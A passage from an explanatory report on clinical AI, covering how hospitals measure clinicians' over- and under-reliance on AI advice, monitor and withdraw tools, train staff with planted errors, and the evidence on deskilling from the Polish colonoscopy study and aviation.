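For diagnosis and treatment, red visits contained more errors than green ones. But in more than half of the visits left in red for diagnosis, the physicians found no clinically important diagnostic error, so a clinician who always aimed for green would change many acceptable diagnoses. The physicians also found such errors in a fifth of green visits, which the "left in red" rate doesn't include. For tests, the colour did not indicate whether a visit contained an error. These comparisons are rough, because two physicians who rated the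 same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

Penda still had good reason to use the measure at first. The alerts were mostly sound, clinicians were ignoring many of them, and errors fell as the rate fell. No type of error became more common with AI. The rate can help a clinic find clinicians who aren't seeing the alerts, but it's a poor target for individuals. Using it as a target would become dangerous if an update made the alerts worse, because clinicians would still be praised for following them.

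### Monitoring reliance in routine care

The override rate, the share of outputs that clinicians reject, has a similar weakness. If it falls from 30% to 10% after a software update, the update may have removed many wrong alerts, which makes care safer. Or the hospital may have started requiring a written reason for every override, which could make care more dangerous because busy clinicians accept outputs to avoid writing one. The override rate would look the same in either case.

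A hospital can learn more by asking experts to review a sample of outputs that clinicians accepted and a sample that they rejected. Suppose clinicians accept 900 outputs in a month and reject 100, and the experts review 50 of each:

| | Reviewed | Clinician was wrong | Estimated total for the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted outputs | 50 | 4 | 72 cases of over-reliance |
| Rejected outputs | 50 | 30 | 60 cases of under-reliance |

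If the experts reviewed only rejected outputs, they would conclude that clinicians should trust the system more, and would miss the larger number of wrong outputs that clinicians had accepted. But the estimate of 72 is imprecise, because four errors in a sample of 50 could mean anywhere from about 28 to 170 errors in the month. The hospital would need a larger sample, or several months of reviews, to detect a modest change.

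The expert panel in the later Kenyan trial used a version of this method, but only for red alerts, so it couldn't find dangerous mistakes that AI Consult had marked green. A hospital should review some cases without an alert too. Ideally, reviewers would judge the output before they learn what the clinician did or what happened to the patient, because a bad outcome can make a reasonable decision look careless.

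Planting errors measures over-reliance more directly, because the hospital knows the output is wrong and only has to check whether the clinician notices. The experiments with deliberately wrong advice worked this way, but a hospital can't let a false result affect a real patient's care. It could use old cases in a training system, or have the software reveal the error before an order goes through. It should include correct outputs too, or clinicians could pass the test by rejecting everything. Clinicians may be more careful if they suspect a test, and planted errors may be easier to spot than the tool's own.

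Incident reports require much less work but miss most problems. Raj Ratwani of MedStar, a US health system, calls them a "weak solution" in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*. Staff may notice that something went wrong without realising that AI contributed. At Penda, staff filed only 12 safety reports during the rollout, while the physicians found treatment errors in about half of the visits they reviewed.

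Reports can still explain serious events that a random sample would probably miss. Seven reports involved clinicians who had AI Consult. In three of them, its advice might have protected the patient if the clinician had seen or followed it. One of these patients was an infant with low oxygen levels who died after AI Consult had recommended oxygen. It's unclear whether the clinician saw the alert, because red alerts didn't appear reliably at the time. In three other cases, AI Consult failed to suggest a safer option, and the record of the seventh lacked the detail needed to judge. Penda found no case in which the advice itself caused harm.

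| Method | Finds over-reliance | Finds under-reliance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Left in red" rate | No | Yes, if the alerts are mostly right | Rewards following wrong alerts |
| Override rate | No | No | Doesn't show which outputs were right |
| Expert review of accepted and rejected outputs | Yes | Yes | Takes time, and experts disagree |
| Planted test errors | Yes | Only with correct outputs mixed in | May not resemble real errors |
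| Incident reports | Sometimes | Sometimes | Staff report few errors and may not link them to AI |

Patient satisfaction is an especially doubtful measure of safety. At Penda, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines went elsewhere for care, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients may have been happier when they left with the medicine they expected.

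### Updates and withdrawal

An AI tool can become less accurate after a software update or a change in the hospital's patient population. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to agree with vendors on who will monitor the tool and how the vendor will announce changes. A hospital can keep a fixed set of past cases and test every new version on them before clinicians see its outputs.

A hospital should also decide in advance when to turn the tool off, because people who have spent money and effort on a system may keep finding reasons to use it. Suppose experts review 50 outputs every month and normally find that 5% are wrong. If the hospital pauses the tool whenever they find at least six errors, it will do so in about 4% of months even when the tool has not got worse. If it waits for two such months in a row, a false alarm becomes very unlikely, and it will still catch a rise in the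 error rate to 20% within two months about nine times in ten. The hospital also needs someone with the authority to stop the tool immediately after a serious injury.

Turning off an alert system is dangerous if clinicians don't know it is off, because they may take the absence of alerts as reassurance. A hospital that withdraws a tool therefore has to tell everyone who used it and make sure that somebody takes over any checks it was doing.

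The Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026) reports that about 60% of clinical AI pilots never reach sustained use, often because the tools fit poorly into clinicians' work. But some hospitals may have been right to stop because local testing showed that the tool was unsafe or unhelpful.

### What official bodies ask for

The Joint Commission and CHAI ask hospitals to put a qualified person in charge of AI, keep the board informed, and monitor each tool according to its risk. Tools that influence clinical decisions need more frequent checks than those that only help with administration. Hospitals should also share reports of AI-related safety events with an independent organisation, without identifying patients or themselves, so that others can learn from them. The guidance is voluntary and sets no minimum accuracy. The two organisations plan to follow it with playbooks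 and a voluntary certification programme.

The NHS in England has more formal standards. DCB0129 requires manufacturers of health IT systems to manage clinical risks and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 requires organisations that use these systems to assess and manage the risks in their own setting, so a hospital can't meet it just by filing the manufacturer's assessment.

The current versions of the NHS clinical risk management standards date from 2018. Yvette Khozam, a pharmacist who leads electronic prescribing at a London NHS trust, argues in *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (2025) that they assume that software behaves consistently and that testing reveals all the risks. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* (2026) largely agrees, acknowledging that the standards don't adequately address AI. Focus groups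 for the review also wanted stronger enforcement and better monitoring after a system goes live. According to BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, nobody routinely checks whether organisations comply.

*Understanding the AI Wave* (Biro and Salvador, 2025), a brief written for AHRQ, describes clinicians as reviewers of AI outputs. It states that readers should not take it as the agency's position. Its chapter on clinicians and AI mainly explains why people are unreliable reviewers. An earlier AHRQ brief recommends giving patients, clinicians and AI systems clear roles and measuring the results.

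Much of this advice is sensible, but little of it has been through a trial:

| Recommendation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Show advice automatically when the clinician is deciding | Earlier research on decision support software, including a review of trials, found that clinicians followed such advice more often |
| Give clinicians an assistant like AI Consult | Random assignment at Penda: fewer errors in the records, but no clear benefit to patients there or in the later trial |
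| Use peer champions, individual feedback and recognition | Better results at Penda after the programme began, but other changes happened around the same time |
| Validate tools locally and monitor them | Expert opinion, supported by studies in which accuracy varied between hospitals |
| Appoint a responsible person or committee | Expert opinion |
| Share incident reports between organisations | Expert opinion |

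A hospital doesn't need a trial to justify checking whether a tool works on its own patients. The case for a programme of coaching and rankings is weaker, because it takes up clinicians' time and could increase over-reliance. A hospital with many clinics could test the programme by introducing it in a random half of them first.

### Making time to check

Hospitals often buy AI to save time, but checking its outputs uses up some of the time saved. Biro and Salvador point out that clinicians may check less carefully in order to get the promised savings. In pilots cited by the Digital Medicine Society, software that drafts notes from a recorded consultation cut documentation time by 31% to 47%. It also gave clinicians the new job of finding and correcting its mistakes.

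Suppose a doctor spends six minutes on each of 20 notes a day, and drafting software cuts that time by 40%, saving 48 minutes. If comparing each draft properly with the consultation takes two minutes per note, the doctor saves only eight minutes a day. If a manager adds two patients to the list on the basis of the 48 minutes, the doctor will no longer have time to check properly and will probably keep up by approving drafts after a quick look.

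Tools that look for clinicians' mistakes can also make visits longer. During Penda's rollout, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it, and the gap was larger in visits where the system ran more checks. For a clinician who sees 20 patients, that difference would add more than an hour to the day. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. Officers in that trial had no extra encouragement to act on the alerts, so they may have spent less time on them, but the trial did not test this explanation.

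The Digital Medicine Society argues that a person in the process provides oversight only if they have the time, information and authority to overrule the system. During the pilot, a hospital can measure how long a proper check takes and include that time in the schedule before promising any savings. If time is short, clinicians could check every draft that changes a medicine and only a sample of routine letters. If the schedule leaves no time for checking, the hospital should judge the tool by its accuracy without a human check, because its outputs will reach patients unchecked.

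## Training clinicians and keeping their skills

Giving clinicians time to check AI outputs helps only if they know how. Courses can teach some of this, but clinicians also need enough clinical skill to recognise a mistake, and using AI every day may weaken that skill.

### What training can teach

Training clinicians to use AI can mean at least four different things:

| What the clinician learns | Example | How a teacher can test it |
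|---|---|---|
| How a system works and fails | A language model can give a confident answer with no evidence behind it | Ask which patients the tool is likely to get wrong |
| How to question it | Asking a chatbot for the evidence against its own diagnosis | Have the clinician question a chatbot that has just given a wrong answer |
| How to judge a single output | Comparing a recommended dose with the patient's blood pressure | Mix wrong outputs with correct ones |
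| How to notice their own biases | Realising that they stopped looking once the AI agreed with them | Compare their first and final answers over many cases |

A doctor can know that language models invent facts and still miss an invented fact in a plausible summary. A written exam about AI would not reveal this weakness.

According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians in the Qazi trial first took a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Under the trial's registration on Veeva's clinical trials site, a 10-hour course would have been enough if it included hands-on practice.

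### A session with planted errors

Clinicians can practise judging AI outputs in a simulation where some of the advice is deliberately wrong. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a simulated intensive care unit in which clinicians reviewed patients with sepsis and received some unsafe AI recommendations. For example, the AI recommended a dramatic increase in vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for a patient with leaky heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. The researchers wanted to measure whether clinicians would reject such advice or ask a senior colleague for help. The same simulation could teach clinicians to do this if it also gave them feedback.

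A session for junior intensive care doctors could work like this:

1. The trainee examines a simulated patient and records a plan.
2. The AI output appears. Over 12 patients, eight outputs are correct and four are wrong.
3. The trainee names a finding that would show the output is wrong, then looks for it. For the vasopressor advice, that could be high blood pressure on the monitor.
4. The trainee accepts, changes or rejects the output, or calls a senior colleague.
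5. The instructor reveals whether the output was right and discusses any clue the trainee missed.
6. At the end, the trainee learns how many wrong outputs they rejected and how many correct ones they accepted.

Several of these steps resemble the advice in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*. The paper recommends an independent first assessment, structured checks for contradictions, and a pause when the AI's advice conflicts with the patient's condition.

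The four errors should be of different kinds. One could contradict the monitor, another could rest on an old blood test, and a third could leave out a treatment the patient needs. The fourth could be impossible to detect at the bedside, so that trainees learn that careful checking doesn't catch every error. Some of the correct outputs should contradict what most trainees would do, because otherwise a trainee could score well by rejecting anything unexpected.

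A session with this many errors can also lead trainees to overestimate how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a trainee answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, the hospital's real system answers 95% correctly, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the system is right 83% of the time. A trainee who came away believing that a third of outputs are wrong would think the system is right in only 33% of disagreements, and would stick with their own answer. The instructor should therefore end the session by telling trainees the real system's error rate in their hospital.

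### What AI courses have achieved

Courses can make physicians more willing to use AI. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence* tested 326 physicians from 39 countries before and after a 90-minute online course. Afterwards, nearly three times as many thought well-used AI was more than 80% accurate in diagnosis and treatment planning. Their test scores also rose, but they could use GPT-4 only in the second test, so the improvement may have come from GPT-4 rather than the course. Greater trust could reduce under-reliance but also increase over-reliance.

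Qazi and colleagues have run three randomised trials with physicians who had already taken an AI course:

| Physicians who completed the trial | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | Access to GPT-4o | Much higher scores with access |
| 44 | Whether some of the advice contained errors | Lower scores with errors |
| 72 | Whether physicians saw a warning display | Higher scores with the display |

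None of these trials measured the effect of training, because every physician had taken a course. In the first, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians with GPT-4o scored 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2), and both groups took about ten minutes per case. According to LUMS, the Pakistani university whose researchers ran the trial, the course covered how to recognise when AI is wrong. But GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so the course had not taught them to get its full benefit.

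A US trial that did not test training, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a much smaller gain. Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The course may not be the reason for the difference, because the Pakistani physicians scored much lower without AI, so they had more to gain, and they used a newer model.

In the trial of erroneous advice, wrong AI advice lowered trained physicians' scores by 14 points. This shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable to AI errors, but not that training is useless, because we don't know how much untrained physicians' scores would have fallen. The course halved the damage if their scores would have fallen by 28 points, and made no difference if they would have fallen by 14. Untrained physicians might even have lost fewer points, because they trusted the AI less.

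Even a short warning may help people resist AI errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which 175 university students played clinicians and classified tissue samples. At random, the researchers told them that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, that it was right 80% of the time, or nothing about its accuracy. Warning students about errors made them less likely to adopt the AI's bias. However, they only had to judge which of two colours of cell was more common, which is far simpler than diagnosing a patient. A warning was not enough for the students in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment.

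People may notice that an AI system changed their mind without knowing whether the change was for the better. The 185 medical students in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* attended a lecture on what AI can and can't do before they used the chatbot. When they used it, 65 became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. The researchers suggest that teachers discuss such cases with students afterwards. Because every student attended the lecture, the exercise can't show whether it prevented any mistakes.

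To measure the effect of a course, researchers could randomly assign half of a group of clinicians to take it, then show everyone the same mix of correct and wrong AI outputs. They should repeat the test several months later, since the effect may fade. All of the studies above used tests or simulated cases, so they can't show whether training protects patients.

### Teaching clinicians about their own biases

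Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, written for the NHS, recommends teaching clinicians to recognise five biases: automation bias, aversion to AI, alert fatigue, confirmation bias and rejection bias. Confirmation bias means accepting an AI output uncritically because it agrees with the clinician's own first idea, and rejection bias means dismissing an output without proper thought because it contradicts that idea.

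Confirmation bias and rejection bias can lead to the same mistake. Suppose a man with pain in his side has a leaking aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the main artery, but his doctor thinks he has a kidney stone. The doctor may stop looking if the AI also suggests a kidney stone, or assume the AI is wrong if it suggests an aneurysm. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) can reveal rejection bias but not confirmation bias, because they leave out cases where the clinician's first answer and the AI agree. To detect confirmation bias, a teacher would need to include some cases in which the AI supports a common mistake.

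The NHS advice is based on interviews and published research, not a trial of the teaching. Health Education England also acknowledges that delaying the AI output can reduce confirmation bias but make rejection bias more likely. Teaching clinicians about biases may not be enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that training aimed only at reducing bias has had inconsistent results, and that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic mistakes about as much as bias does. Doctors with such gaps need to learn the missing facts, for example that an aneurysm can feel like a kidney stone.

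A 2025 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* (JAMIA) focuses more on how doctors and AI systems work together. Healthcare Purchasing News lists its five guiding questions, which are roughly:

- What information should the AI present, and in what format?
- Should it appear immediately, after the doctor's own review, or when the doctor turns it on?
- How does the system show the way it reached its answer?
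- How does it affect bias and complacency?
- What are the risks of relying on it for a long time?

A teacher could use these questions to discuss a particular tool with trainees, but most of the questions are for the people who design or buy it. A junior doctor, for example, usually can't change when its output appears. The questions also don't come with answers, and the evidence on explanations and timing is mixed.

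### How loss of skill could increase reliance

Using AI could gradually make clinicians worse at overseeing it:

1. Clinicians do less of the task without AI.
2. Their own skill declines.
3. They catch fewer of the AI's errors.
4. The AI seems more accurate, so they rely on it more.

The last step can happen even if the AI hasn't improved. Suppose a system gives 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong:

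| | Before the clinician loses skill | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors the clinician catches | 60% | 30% |
| Errors caught | 30 | 15 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 35 |
| Error rate the clinician sees | 3% | 1.5% |

The clinician sees half as many errors and may conclude that the system has become twice as reliable, even though errors reaching patients have risen from 20 to 35.

The third step has some indirect support, because people with less training seem more likely to be misled by AI errors. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, correct AI feedback improved accuracy by about 13 percentage points for both students and participants overall. Wrong feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6 points for students and 4.8 points overall. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20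 breast-imaging residents, more senior residents were much less susceptible to automation bias. This simulation was small and used written descriptions instead of images.

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* found that experience could protect against both kinds of error in diagnosing ear infections. It used one score for being misled by the AI and another for sticking with a wrong answer when the AI was right. Lower scores are better:

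| | Misled by AI | Kept a wrong answer despite correct AI |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Up to 5 years' experience | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 6–10 years | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| 11 years or more | 0.9 | 0.68 |

These studies compare different people, so they don't show what happens when an expert loses practice. An experienced doctor who has become slower at spotting a disease may still know much more about it than a student.

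### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that using AI can weaken clinicians' performance without it comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). During a colonoscopy, endoscopists look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one.

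In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths during colonoscopy. As part of a trial, the software was on for some days and off for others. Researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months afterwards. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after AI arrived, because staff were still getting used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

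The table shows detection rates without AI. Some of the figures for individual centres follow from the totals in the paper.

| Centre | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |
| All | 28.4% | 22.4% | −6.0 |

The overall fall has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points and remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Most of it came from Centres 1 and 3, which had the highest rates at the start. Some of their decline could be regression to the mean, since an unusually good three months is likely to be followed by a more ordinary period. The fall was 15.1 points among the five female endoscopists and 2.9 among the 14 men. Nobody has explained this difference, and with so few women, one or two people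 could have had a large effect on their result.

The centres also took more patients from their waiting lists, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The number of procedures in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier endoscopists may have hurried. The researchers couldn't check for hurrying because they had no record of how long endoscopists spent examining the bowel while withdrawing the instrument.

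Another reason for caution is that the detection rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% endoscopists had achieved before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the rate by an average of 8.1 points. A change in patients or workload could have reduced detection both with and without AI, but so could endoscopists becoming less attentive because of AI.

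The study found no decline in how often endoscopists detected more dangerous growths. They found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy both before and after AI was introduced, and six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a harmful decline.

Even if AI caused the overall fall, the endoscopists may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. They had an average of 27.6 years' experience, so they were unlikely to forget in three months how to find adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they may have become less motivated and focused when working without AI. In a letter about the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite eye-tracking research in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when using AI, possibly because they were waiting for it to mark something. A reminder to search the whole bowel might help an inattentive endoscopist, while more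 practice might not.

### Can AI teach instead?

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, argue that clinicians may be shifting their effort instead of simply getting worse. If AI reliably spots growths, an endoscopist can spend more effort on reaching hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that clinicians need when AI is missing or wrong. To preserve them, they recommend regular practice without AI and measuring performance with and without AI separately.

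This trade-off could be worthwhile if patients do better overall, but the Polish results don't show that they did. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their work as hypothesis-generating and call for better trials.

A longer study found that endoscopists' performance without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial, describes the study, in which Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists for three years and analysed more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Endoscopists who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved even when they worked without AI, while the performance of those with lower rates did not change.

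AI could teach endoscopists by showing them growths they have overlooked. An endoscopist who searches carefully before seeing the AI's mark learns what to look for next time, but one who waits for the mark gets less practice at searching. This might explain why only the stronger endoscopists improved in one study, although they could also have improved over the three years without AI. The study took place at one centre, its researchers included developers of the software, and it did not examine beginners as a group.

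The editorial says that the fall in Poland was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, but Budzyń and colleagues don't report this, and all of their endoscopists were experienced. The two studies' results may differ because the centres were different, or because attention drops in the first few months and later recovers. Neither study randomly assigned endoscopists to work with or without AI for a long period, which would be the best way to find out.

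Over time, clinicians at Penda who had AI Consult also triggered fewer red alerts, perhaps because they had learned from earlier alerts or had learned what to type to avoid them.

### Trainees who never acquire the skill

An experienced clinician who loses a skill may be able to regain it with practice, but a trainee who always uses AI may never acquire it. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, call this "never skilling". They also warn of "mis-skilling", citing a 2025 article by Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin on supervising trainees who use AI. A study like the Polish one would not detect never skilling, because these trainees have no earlier performance to compare with.

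So far, there is more evidence that students use AI than that it harms their learning. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* cites a survey of 438 students in Austria in which 80% had used AI for their studies, but cautions that such figures are not direct evidence of dependence or poor reasoning. Ong and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gained shallower knowledge from language models than from searching the web, but the experiment did not examine clinical training.

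Trainees may do better work with AI without learning more. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* tested software that helped medical students write notes about simulated patients. Most of the lower-performing students scored better on notes written partly with AI, but 10 of 47 students thought the software might make it harder for them to learn to write a good note. Researchers would need to test students later without the software to find out whether it does.

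Ong and colleagues suggest restricting trainees' access to AI until they have basic clinical skills. One objection is that the weakest trainees may need AI most. In the exercise with 185 medical students, those who did worst before using the chatbot gained the most from it. A hospital could protect patients and still give trainees practice by showing them the AI output only after they have committed to a plan, or by sending it to their supervisor first.

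Supervisors can also ask questions that make trainees explain their reasoning:

- What did you think before you saw the AI output, and what was your evidence?
- What did the output add?
- What did you check, and what would have made you reject it?

A trainee who can answer only the second question may have copied the output. The supervisor can ask them to examine the patient again or work through a similar case without AI. This takes more time than approving the final plan, but a correct plan doesn't show whether the trainee could have made it unaided.

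### Lessons from aviation

Airlines have dealt with a similar problem for decades. As automation spread, some younger pilots became so dependent on it that a senior pilot called them "children of the magenta line", after the computer-drawn route on their displays. According to Ong and colleagues, airlines now encourage pilots to fly manually in suitable conditions, and the EU requires 48 hours of simulator training every three years.

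They propose several similar measures for medicine:

| Proposal | Possible example | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario training | A simulated patient whose AI advice is wrong | Long use in aviation, and simulation training in medicine |
| Benchmarking clinicians | A regular test without AI | The UK's diabetic eye screening programme already tests the people who read its images |
| Minimum unaided practice | A set number of cases each month without AI | Pilots' experience of losing and regaining manual skills |
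| Surprise breaks from AI | Turning the software off without notice for a session | A proposal for testing dependence on AI |

Their article reports no new data. The comparison with aviation is also imperfect, because aircraft of the same model are much more alike than patients are. An automatic landing system has defined limits, such as a maximum crosswind, so pilots know when they mustn't use it. A language model may give no sign that a question is beyond its abilities, so it's harder to teach a doctor when to stop using it.

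Practising without AI could also harm patients. If AI really raises the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points, doing 100 of every 1,000 colonoscopies without it would mean finding adenomas in about eight fewer patients. Suppose this practice prevented a six-point fall in unaided detection, but the software was unavailable for only 10 of the other 900 colonoscopies. During those outages, endoscopists would find adenomas in less than one extra patient on average. Unaided practice on real patients would therefore be hard to justify unless it also helped endoscopists notice what the AI misses in the other examinations.

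Endoscopists could instead practise on recorded examinations, so that no patient goes without AI. Recordings would also make benchmarking easier. A hospital would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies from before a fall and 800 from after it to reliably detect that one endoscopist's detection rate had dropped from 28% to 22%. In the Polish study, the average endoscopist performed about 42 in the first period and 34 in the second. With a fixed set of recordings containing known growths, a hospital would need far fewer examinations and could show each endoscopist which kinds of growth they were missing.
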